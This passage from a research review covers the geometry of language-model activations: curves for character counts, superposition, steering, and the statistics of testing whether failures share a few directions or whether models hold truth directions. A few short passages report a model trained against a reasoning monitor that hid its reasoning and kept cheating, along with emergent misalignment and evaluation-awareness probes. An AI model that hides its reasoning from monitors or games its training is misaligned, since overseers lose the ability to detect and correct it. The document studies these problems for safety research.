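The single number θ locates every point on this curve, so its intrinsic dimension is one. But the curve spans two directions for each of its m frequencies. If θ is spread evenly around the circle, these directions all have the same variance, and the effective rank is exactly 2m, or 2,000 for a curve with a thousand frequencies.

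The extra frequencies make nearby numbers easier to tell apart. Suppose the numbers 1 to 150 are spaced evenly around the circle. With one frequency, neighbouring numbers are 2.4 degrees apart as seen from the origin. With three, they are 5.2 degrees apart, because the higher frequencies turn faster.

As a side effect, similarity no longer falls steadily with distance but rebounds along the way, which engineers call ringing. With three frequencies, the cosine similarity of two points separated by an angle δ is the average of cos δ, cos 2δ and cos 3δ. It drops from 1 to −0.44 at about 75 degrees, climbs back to roughly zero at 125 degrees, and is −0.33 at 180 degrees.

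A nearest-neighbour estimator would estimate the curve's dimension as one only if the sample were dense enough. With a thousand frequencies and a few hundred points, most neighbours would be roughly at right angles to each other, and the estimate would be well above one.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a similar curve in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examines how the model predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens without their positions on the page, so it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability.

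For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the activations after an early layer, then applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six directions explained 95% of the variance, and the averages formed one twisting curve within them. Sine and cosine waves like those in the example explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal directions.

Gurnee and colleagues explain why a single direction would represent the count badly, even though a linear regression could predict it very accurately (R² = 0.985). To keep 150 counts distinct along a straight line, the model would need activations of vastly different lengths, or the gaps between counts would be too small to stand out from noise. Normalisation makes this worse by rescaling activations to similar lengths. Using 150 directions at right angles would separate the counts but take up far too much of the space. The curve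 is a compromise between these two extremes, and it shows the ringing expected when many distinct points are squeezed into a few dimensions.

The researchers also described the character count with ten sparse features that together covered the curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. The same representation can therefore be described with one coordinate, six linear directions or ten features.

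### Comparing the count with the line width

The model represents the line width on a similar curve at the tokens for line breaks. An attention head compares two activations by multiplying each by a matrix and taking the dot product of the results. In the example with sines and cosines, a single matrix can rotate the first pair of directions by an angle φ, the second by 2φ, the third by 3φ, and so on. This moves every point p(θ) to p(θ + φ), which slides the whole curve along itself.

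Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that align each character count with a slightly larger line width, so the heads attend most strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever its width. If the count and the width each lay along one direction, a head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

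One head cannot reliably tell how many characters remain, because it can give similar outputs for 5 and 17. Several heads with different offsets together give a clear estimate, represented mostly in two directions. Later in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that do not. On real data, such a boundary in three dimensions ranked a position with a line break above one without a break 91% of the time.

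The researchers tested this account by intervening on the model:

- Removing the count subspace greatly worsened predictions only when the next token was a line break. They used random subspaces of the same size as a control.
- In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Doing so within the six directions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.
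- They noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

This is strong evidence that a few directions control one decision, because the activations, the weights and the interventions all support the same account. A smaller experiment also links the curve to the ability to predict line breaks. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on this task. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve formed.

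Other ordered quantities vary in how many directions they need. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) also applied PCA to averages, for several quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. One direction held more than 90% of the variance for the column of a table and for the nesting depth of brackets. Indentation in code needed two or three directions, and the magnitude of a number needed four or five, with no clear order along them. The bracket result is weaker than the 90% figure suggests, at least in the smallest model, where depth zero stood apart but depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical averages.

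Some quantities have more than one coordinate. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) recovered a map of the night sky from several open models with roughly 100 billion parameters. The positions lie on a sphere, which has two coordinates but occupies three directions.

### Steering along a curve or a straight line

If a model represents a quantity along a curve, adding a fixed direction to its activations can change more than that quantity. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Shape of Beliefs* by giving Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, so its activations had to contain information about the mean and standard deviation. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept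 the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve.

They then tried to shift the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700 moved the mean to about 500 but also made the predicted numbers much more spread out. Steering along the curve moved the mean while keeping the standard deviation much closer to 100. The straight path seems to pass through a region that ordinary activations do not reach, just as the midpoint between two points on a circle lies inside the circle.

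*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. Along the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in order, while along a straight line it often jumped between non-adjacent days. By the paper's measure, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than those along the line.

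The curve does better partly because the researchers fitted it through the average activations for the intermediate values, which the straight line does not use. The straight line's failure is more informative, because it shows that these quantities do not each correspond to one direction that can be adjusted independently.

Even so, the curves that researchers have measured occupy too few directions to explain an effective rank in the thousands. The curve for character count has one coordinate and occupies six directions. If an activation had 20 such coordinates, each with six directions of its own, they would occupy only 120.

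### More features than dimensions

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage's group at Anthropic studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training small networks on artificial features. In one example, a network had two dimensions for five features. When features were often active at the same time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

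Sharing dimensions causes interference, where one feature affects the measurement of another. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, its two neighbours each appear to have strength 0.31, and the other two −0.81. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero, which leaves the real feature at 0.69. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are active with strength 1, that feature appears to have strength 0.62 before the subtraction and 0.31 after it, so the network wrongly detects it. The method therefore works only if few features are active at once. It also needs the nonlinear step of setting negative results to zero because, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains, a purely linear network can represent at most as many features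 as it has dimensions.

Larger spaces have room for many more nearly orthogonal directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. If 100 features of strength 1 are active, together they typically shift the reading of another feature by about 0.16, because their random errors partly cancel. With 1,000 active features, the shift is about 0.5, which is hard to distinguish from a real signal.

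Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many dimensions would guarantee accurate readings in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* Suppose there are m features with strengths between −1 and 1, at most k of them active, and the model must read each one with a single dot product, to within an error ε. If the cosine between any two directions is smaller than ε/k, the total interference is at most ε. For a fixed ε, enough such directions exist when the number of dimensions is on the order of

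k² log m.

They also proved that reading features with dot products can't be done in far fewer dimensions. By this formula, squaring the number of features only doubles the dimensions needed, but doubling the number of active features quadruples them. Nonlinear methods can recover the features from only about k log(m/k) dimensions, so an activation may contain a feature even if a dot product with a single direction can't recover it accurately.

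Real models may still work when their directions overlap more than random ones would. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compares token embeddings in dozens of open models and takes the mean cosine plus two standard deviations as the limit of accidental overlap. In one large group of models, this limit was mostly about 0.09 or less, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. It is not yet known whether features in later layers overlap as much.

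Superposition can combine with curvature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) treats an activation as a sum of points on a few curves or surfaces, chosen from a large collection. A thousand curves like the one for character counts would need 6,000 separate directions, more than Llama-3.1-8B has, so some would have to overlap. But if only three curves were active, three coordinates would locate the activation. Bhalla and colleagues use this as a working model and do not claim that real networks follow it exactly.

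Superposition explains a high rank more easily than a low estimate of intrinsic dimension. Suppose 20 of 10,000 features are active in each activation, with varying strengths. While the same 20 stay active, the activation can vary in only 20 directions, though all the features together span the whole space. But a nearest-neighbour estimator would give about 20 only if neighbouring points shared the same active features. There are more than 10^61 ways to choose 20 features from 10,000, so if features occurred independently, a sample of 10,000 texts would almost never contain the same combination twice. A low estimate therefore suggests that certain combinations keep recurring.

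### Many regions with their own directions

Recurring combinations would make activations gather in clusters. Suppose there are 300 clusters, each a flat patch with ten directions that no other patch uses. With enough points in each patch, a nearest-neighbour estimator would give an intrinsic dimension of about ten. But together the patches would occupy 3,000 directions, and the differences between their centres could add as many as 299 more.

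Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of this kind to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B in *From Directions to Regions*. It describes an activation x in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise,

where μ_k is the centre of the region, z is a list of ten numbers, and the columns of W_k are the region's ten directions. The researchers fitted versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each to 100 million activations. They chose ten directions per region as a practical compromise, so this number is not an estimate of the dimension.

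Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. Within it, one direction was associated with sports leagues and another with committees and congresses. Other regions covered broad themes, such as film genres. Gemma's regions mostly followed particular words when there were many regions, while Llama's mostly followed themes. These results fit the clustering by final word that Osman and colleagues found, but they also suggest that words are not the only basis for clusters.

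The boundaries between regions are partly a product of the method, which can cover a single curved surface with several flat patches. Shafran and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of 670 regions. For 61% of the regions, at least one neighbour had the same theme, and for 20% all three did. Emotions, for example, covered several neighbouring regions.

Both the region an activation is in and its position within that region can affect what a model does. The researchers tested which parts of the description they could use to change specific information in Gemma. For the continent associated with an entity, using only the centres of the regions scored about 86%, the same as using the full description. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres reduced the score from 80% to 39%, so changing that information also depends on the directions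 within the regions.

### One input, one task and the whole model

Estimates of intrinsic dimension measure how many directions a single input's activation can vary in while staying close to the activations of similar texts. There may be ten or twenty such directions for one input and just as few for another, but the two sets can differ.

The number of directions a task needs depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Six directions were enough to change Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count and, as a result, whether it broke the line. But the model also had to predict the next word, which requires information outside those six directions.

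A count of directions for the whole model has to cover every kind of text and every task. At the layer Wang and colleagues tested, keeping Llama-3.1-8B's predictions almost intact required nearly 4,000 residual-stream directions. Each task could still need only a small number, because different tasks can use different directions.

The direction counts for separate tasks can't be added up, because the tasks may share directions. In a 4,096-dimensional space, removing any six directions removes, on average, about 0.15% of the squared length of a randomly oriented feature. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found for one set of features may also carry others. They consider this less likely for the character count, which is active at almost every token, so other features could rarely use the same directions without interference.

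## What it would take to show that failures share a few directions

Separate tasks can use overlapping directions, and so can separate failures. The claim that failures share a few directions has four versions, each of which adds something to the one before:

- Detection: failures of one kind, such as false statements, differ from successes along a few directions, so a monitor can detect them there.
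- Causation: those directions also produce the failures. Steering along them causes failures, and ablating them prevents failures.
- Sharing: different kinds of failure, such as false statements and malicious advice, depend on the same few directions.
- Coverage: correcting a model along those directions would correct most of its failures, including kinds that nobody has tested for.

A direction can detect failures without causing them. If a model makes more mistakes in long answers, a direction that tracks length will help detect mistakes, but steering along it may change only the length.

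### What low intrinsic dimension leaves open

A low intrinsic dimension for ordinary activations does not imply any of these versions. Suppose a layer's activations lie on a circle, so their intrinsic dimension is one, and the model fails on every other arc when the circle is divided into 20 equal arcs. Failures and successes then have the same average and no straight line separates them, so even the detection claim is false. Or suppose the activations fill a flat region with 20 dimensions. Twenty kinds of failure could each have their own direction, at right angles to the rest, and correcting one kind would leave the other 19 unchanged.

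Low dimension also doesn't limit which directions affect behaviour. In the GPT-2 experiments of *Variance Is Not Importance*, keeping 256 of 768 principal directions preserved about 99.9% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 47 to 145. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that variance and behavioural effect must be measured separately.

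Unusual inputs can also fall outside the region that ordinary ones occupy. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that a small network trained on data in a flat subspace can remain very sensitive to changes perpendicular to it. The training examples have no component in those perpendicular directions, so training leaves the random initial weights unchanged there. This sensitivity increases as the data occupy fewer dimensions.

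A high dimension wouldn't refute the claims either, because one direction could cause many failures in a space with thousands of others.

### Why failures might share structure

In *Thousand-dimensional structure*, Africa and Irving of Resolution base their case for shared structure on the training text. A language model learns from the writing of many people in many situations, and knowing one thing about a writer helps to predict other things about them. Someone who writes malicious code may well be malicious in other ways. A model that learns to predict text will learn to group such behaviours, whether or not its developers want it to.

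One account, the Persona Selection Model, treats later training as a choice among characters the model has already learned. Suppose 1% of those characters are malicious, and malicious characters write insecure code ten times as often as the others. By Bayes' rule, one example of insecure code raises the probability of a malicious character to 9%, two independent examples raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 91%. The model then also takes on that character's other habits. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

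The argument is most convincing for failures that occur together in people, such as malice and deceit. It gives much less reason to expect malicious advice to share directions with mistakes in arithmetic, which well-meaning people also make. It is also about behaviour, and the characters' activations could form separate clusters instead of lying along a few lines.

If roughly a thousand dimensions describe how behaviours go together, as Africa and Irving hope, developers might need fewer training examples to align a model, and could tolerate more errors in them. But a thousand is many more than "a few". If each dimension corresponded to one direction in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, which Africa and Irving do not claim, they would account for about a quarter of the stream's dimensions.

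Africa and Irving worry most that a model has enough weights for bad behaviour to move into another thousand dimensions. They point to experiments in which a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to hide that reasoning and kept cheating. Similarly, training a model to ignore a cue that encourages flattery can make its written reasoning less faithful. Much depends on whether all of a model's goal-directed behaviour comes from the character it plays, because any that doesn't could bypass corrections to that character. They add that the structure learned from human text can't stay the same once models exceed human ability.

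### What an average can hide

Most tests begin with a mean-difference direction, the average activation for failures minus the average for successes. This calculation always returns a vector, even for two groups chosen at random. With 100 activations in each random group, its length is typically 14% of the distance from a single activation to the overall average. Researchers usually rescale the vector to length one, which hides how short it was.

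An average can also combine unrelated failures. Suppose 25 equally common kinds of failure shift activations by the same amount, each in its own direction at right angles to the others. The mean difference across all the failures has a cosine of 1/√25, or 0.2, with each of the 25 directions. It would look like a shared direction even though no two kinds of failure share one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a useful check, which is to calculate the difference for each pair of examples separately and measure its cosine with the average.

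Counting principal directions can mislead in a similar way. Subtracting the average from n examples leaves at most n − 1 directions, whatever the model does, so an analysis with one vector for each of ten kinds of failure can't find more than nine. Small samples also make failures look easy to detect. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 points, so only its accuracy on new cases is informative.

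The share of the leading direction needs a baseline too. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, calculated directions for four emotions in the speech model Moshi by subtracting the average for neutral speech from the average for each emotion. One direction held 61% to 64% of the total squared length of the four vectors. If every pair among m vectors has cosine c, this share is

(1 + (m − 1)c) / m.

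The best single direction captures 25% of the total squared length of four unit vectors at right angles to each other, and 62.5% if every pair has a cosine of 0.5. But it captures nearly as much, 60%, if three of the vectors have cosines of 0.7 with each other and the fourth is at right angles to them. Kuli's result is closer to this last case, because the directions for happy, angry and surprised were alike and the one for sad was not.

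Subtracting the same baseline also makes directions more alike. Suppose the averages for neutral, angry and sad speech differed from the overall average by equal amounts in three unrelated directions. The directions for angry minus neutral and sad minus neutral would then have a cosine of 0.5. The same could happen with factual errors and malicious advice if both were compared with the same set of good answers. Using a separate, matched set of good answers for each failure would avoid this.

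An analyst can also fix the number of dimensions before looking at any data. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) map failures on two axes they picked themselves, so the map cannot show that failures have two dimensions.

### Why beating chance is easy

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 when d is 4,096. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore more than six standard deviations above zero, yet only 1% of one direction's squared length lies along the other, because that share is the square of the cosine. For directions in the space of a model's weights, d is the number of trained parameters, so even smaller cosines can exceed chance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a standard deviation below 0.00001 for one set of weights.

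Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so random directions are also the wrong comparison. Two differences, each between the means of two random groups of activations, typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio. If PR is 25, this is 0.2, or about 13 times the value for random directions.

Comparing averages without subtracting a common mean is worse still, because even random activations can have a high cosine similarity. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. In its middle layers, two random activations of the same type had a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and a text activation and an image activation had one of 0.65.

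Shuffling the labels is a harder test than comparing with random directions. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, built a steering vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, from pairs of prompts. They then rebuilt the vector 320 times, each time flipping a coin for each pair to decide which member counted as positive. The cosines between the rebuilt vectors and the real one had a standard deviation of 0.577, compared with 0.014 for random directions, and a quarter of the rebuilt vectors had cosines above 0.5. The differences within pairs lay largely along one line, so flipping some of them often produced much the same vector or its opposite. Using more pairs would not necessarily reduce this spread.

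*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with an average steering effect of 0.124 for real vectors and close to zero for shuffled ones. But a shuffled vector is as likely to point against the real one as along it, so the shuffled vectors' effects can cancel out in the average, and their spread is more informative.

### Matching topic, style and format

Directions for two failures may resemble each other because the examples share a topic, a writing style or an answer format. Kuli used recordings of the same ten speakers for every emotion. When Kuli built one emotion's direction from five speakers and another's from the other five, the similarity between emotions fell by about a third. Across the two groups, the direction for angry speech had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with the direction for surprised speech. The 0.60 is almost as high as the data allow,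 because even the same emotion reached only 0.65.

In multiple-choice tests, a steering vector may favour an answer letter instead of a meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. After one reassignment, steering still favoured the old target letter by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, while its effect on the intended meaning was −0.33. Two failures measured with the same answer letters could therefore share a direction that mostly favours one letter. On another dataset, however, the vectors followed meaning more than letters.

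The best remedy is to vary format independently of the property of interest. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined classifiers that supposedly detect whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is processing a test or an ordinary request. A standard classifier labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in the style of a benchmark. A classifier trained on both kinds of prompt in both formats labelled only 7.2% of them as tests. But the tests and ordinary requests still came from different sources, so the new classifier may partly detect the source.

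Statistical correction can't replace such a design when each label comes from a different source. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used a different dataset for each of three types of reasoning. The activations formed separate clusters with estimated dimensions of 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6, and a classifier identified the type with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to chance after a correction for dataset, number of options and answer length. But because each type had its own dataset, correcting for dataset also removed any differences between the types. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the clusters reflect reasoning or format.

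### Testing a direction on other failures

If different failures share a few directions, directions found from some kinds of failure should also work on a kind that wasn't used to find them. A fair test would take directions from, say, four kinds of failure and fix the layer, the number of directions and the steering strength before trying them on a fifth kind with a different topic, source and format. It would then compare the results with those from a direction found using the fifth kind itself.

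Zeng and colleagues made this comparison between text and images. In UniAR's middle layers, vectors from text affected images on average 84% as much as vectors from images did, and vectors from images affected text 74% as much as vectors from text did. Vectors for left and right hardly transferred at all, so a positive result was not guaranteed. For failures, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) averaged directions from three behaviours and applied the average to a fourth, with partial success.

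The test should include cases where the supposed correction would be wrong. Luo and colleagues tested their vectors both when users were right and when they were wrong. In three of four comparisons, the vectors improved the model's score when the user was wrong but lowered it when the user was right. The vectors may simply have made the models contradict users.

Researchers can test causation and sharing together by ablating the direction for false statements and checking whether malicious advice becomes rarer, then doing the reverse. Repeating this for every pair of failures shows whether each direction affects only its own failure or the others too. The model's ordinary abilities must survive, because a model reduced to producing gibberish would also stop giving malicious advice. The control should therefore be a direction whose ablation disrupts unrelated predictions about as much as ablating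 the real one does.

Even with such a control, a partial overlap can look like a shared cause. In Luo and colleagues' experiment on one behaviour in one layer of Qwen3-14B, directions with a cosine of about 0.3 with the real vector had 73% of its steering effect, and random directions had 26.5%. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) used 20 concept directions with an average cosine of 0.50, so ablating one also removed part of the others. To handle this overlap, the experimenters subtracted from one direction its components along the other 19, then ablated what was left. Applied to failures, this method would show whether the direction for false statements affects malicious advice only through the part it shares with the direction for malicious advice.

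### Checking what remains

Information carried by an ablated direction may remain elsewhere in the activation. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation (y, y), where a classifier might read only the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new classifier can read y from the second. The model's performance collapses if the model uses the first coordinate and is unaffected if it uses the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

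Jiang found this pattern in a small transformer trained to track how deeply brackets are nested. Ablating one direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a retrained classifier could still read the depth perfectly. Jiang then repeatedly removed the classifier's direction and trained a new one. Removing 32 of the layer's 128 dimensions in this way eliminated 83% of the model's above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% for 32 random dimensions. Removing 100 random dimensions eliminated 59%, so a random control has to remove the same number of dimensions. Even after the repeated removals, a new classifier was right 31% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. The method also can't remove information that only a nonlinear classifier can read.

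For failures, the equivalent is to correct a model, collect the failures that survive, and look for new directions among them. Some usually survive. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), ablation reduced one type of failure from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. If new directions keep appearing, the original few were not enough. The search should also cover failures outside the original set. Africa and Irving fear that bad behaviour will move into other dimensions, and if it does, it may take a different form.

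Whether a correction fixes "most" failures also depends on how one counts them. If 900 of 1,000 test cases involve the same kind of failure, correcting that kind alone fixes 90% of the cases and leaves every other kind untouched. Reporting results separately for each kind would reveal this. Researchers cannot test kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, so the best available evidence for the coverage claim would be repeated success on kinds they set aside before choosing their directions.

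## Factual errors and wrong answers

Several studies report that language models have a truth direction, along which activations for true statements differ from those for false ones. This makes factual errors a natural place to look for a shared direction. But a direction found on one set of questions often fails on another, and a probe that detects errors well may be detecting something other than falsehood. Researchers have also studied cases where a model answers a question correctly but gets it wrong when the question is reworded. These errors can be predicted from the same few measurements, but the directions that correct them differ from case to case.

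### Fitting a truth direction

To fit a truth direction, researchers run a model on statements labelled true or false, record the last token's activation at one layer, and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation. The simplest probe uses the mean-difference direction. Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and near 0 for a probe that ranks almost every pair in the wrong order.

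Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, used short statements on six topics, such as cities, inventors and Spanish translations. They chose the layer where the average activations for true and false statements were farthest apart relative to the variation within each group. On statements about animals in Llama-3.1-8B, four types of probe all separated true from false with an AUROC of 1.0. In a copy of the model with random weights, the probes reached only 0.50 to 0.58, so the direction that separates true from false statements comes from the model's training, not the probe.

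Negation is a harder test because a probe that detects only that "Paris" and "France" belong together would be right about "Paris is in France" but wrong about "Paris is not in France". Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. They concluded that only more capable models represent truth consistently. But their threshold for success was low, since they counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

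The result also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements, which they classified almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, as expected from a probe that ignores the word "not". In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of statement. A test at a single early layer could therefore suggest that a model has no general truth direction when a later layer has one.

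Bao and colleagues also tested probes trained on simple statements on other tasks, using Llama-3.1-8B. The probes beat chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and on TriviaQA. They generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. Adding wrong worked examples to the prompt made almost no difference, so the probes seem to respond to the final answer and not to earlier falsehoods.

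As a practical test, they sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question and kept only those that the probe rated as probably true. Accuracy rose from 55.29% to 64.06%, with 80.26% of the answers kept. These figures imply that the probe removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, so it is a useful filter but misses most errors.

### Transfer between sets of questions

Probes trained on ordinary questions transfer less well. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a probe to distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Probes transferred between three sets of factual questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those and the biology or mathematics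 questions.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5. The directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, had a cosine above 0.7, and these two probes transferred well. Azizian and colleagues call the directions largely orthogonal, which is too strong, since a cosine of 0.4 is an angle of 66 degrees. They also trained probes that use few coordinates, and most pairs of these probes had less than 15% of their coordinates in common. This is weak evidence of separate directions, because when several coordinates carry the same information, which of them a probe uses may be almost arbitrary.

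Their test of combined directions is more convincing. For each dataset, the best combination of the other six datasets' directions performed worse than the dataset's own probe. A single probe trained on the other six datasets together also did substantially worse. If all seven datasets shared a few truth directions, any six should have been enough to find them.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, had more success with joint training. They started with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. The models read these answers instead of writing their own. The table gives the AUROC on TruthfulQA, then the average across SciQ (science), CommonsenseQA (common sense) and FEVER (fact-checking).

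| Model | TruthfulQA | Other datasets, trained on TruthfulQA only | Other datasets, trained on several but not the one tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

A probe trained only on TruthfulQA performed close to chance on other datasets, but training on several datasets helped a lot in every model except the GPT-2 family. The GPT-2 models were smaller than the others and were also not instruction-tuned, so it is unclear why they were the exception. Cho and colleagues may have had better results than Azizian's group because Cho's datasets did not include mathematics, or because Cho's models did not write the answers.

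*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) could reconcile these findings. It proposes that some truth directions work across almost all domains, some work in a few, and others work in only one. Its probes transferred well between most domains but failed on sycophantic lies and on lies told when the context reverses which answer is expected. Training on all the domains together restored good performance. A version of cosine similarity that accounts for how much activations vary in each direction predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). Azizian and colleagues got an R² of only 0.35 with ordinary cosine similarity, so some of the apparent disagreement about shared directions may come from how researchers measure similarity.

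In causal tests from the same work, steering along a domain-specific direction changed behaviour more than steering along a general one. A general direction can therefore be useful for detecting falsehoods while having less influence on whether the model produces them.

### How many directions one dataset needs

Cho and colleagues also tested how many directions a probe needs within TruthfulQA. They used partial least squares, which finds directions in which the activations vary most closely with the label. Accuracy was highest with two to eight directions in all 11 models, and a single direction gave an AUROC within 0.07 of the best in each. In GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32. A probe with many directions fits noise more easily when examples are limited, so the best number of directions partly depends on the amount of data.

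They then steered Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction while it answered new TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 52% with the strongest push towards correct answers, and 61% with an equally strong push the other way. Steering along random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. The probe's direction therefore affects the answers, but steering along it reduced errors by less than a tenth.

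In a third test, on five models, Cho and colleagues swapped part of the activation between a right and a wrong answer, and looked for the part that best reversed the prediction of correctness. Parts with one to five dimensions worked best. The team did not test whether those dimensions had the same effect on datasets other than TruthfulQA, so the result supports a low-dimensional mechanism for TruthfulQA but not a shared mechanism for factual errors.

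### Falsehood or writing style

A probe could score well by detecting how false answers are written. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, provides evidence of this from text embeddings, the vectors that a separate model, called a sentence encoder, assigns to whole passages. The study does not use the internal activations of the model that wrote the answers. It divides hallucinations, or false and unsupported outputs, into three types:

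- The answer ignores a document supplied with the question, so its embedding stays closer to the question than to the document.
- The answer invents material, such as a fictitious institution, that takes it outside the region of plausible answers.
- The answer has the right topic and vocabulary but the wrong fact, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

For the first type, Marín divided the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and document. On 10,000 examples from HaluEval, a benchmark whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request, this ratio had an average AUROC of 0.81. A simpler measure, the similarity between texts, reached 0.94. This suggests that HaluEval's false answers differ from its true ones in obvious ways.

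Marín therefore collected 212 false answers from one person, who wrote down whatever came to mind without looking anything up. When each false answer was paired with a right one, choosing the answer closer to the question identified the right one in 69% to 78% of pairs, compared with 88% to 97% in HaluEval. Accuracy was 88% on explanations of how something works, but 57% on subjects where answers follow a fixed template. Another person's mistakes might be easier or harder to detect.

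For errors of the third type, Marín used TruthfulQA, where the false answers are common misconceptions. A detector based on the typical direction from question to true answer had an AUROC of 0.535, and its confidence interval included chance. A more flexible classifier reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers tend to be longer and more hedged.

This result does not rule out a truth direction inside a model. On the same benchmark, Cho and colleagues' probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 using the model's activations, which could reflect facts it learned in training. Answer length alone gave 0.54, and a probe still reached 0.926 on paraphrased answers to unseen questions. But the probe could have used style if the paraphrases of true answers remained more hedged than those of false ones.

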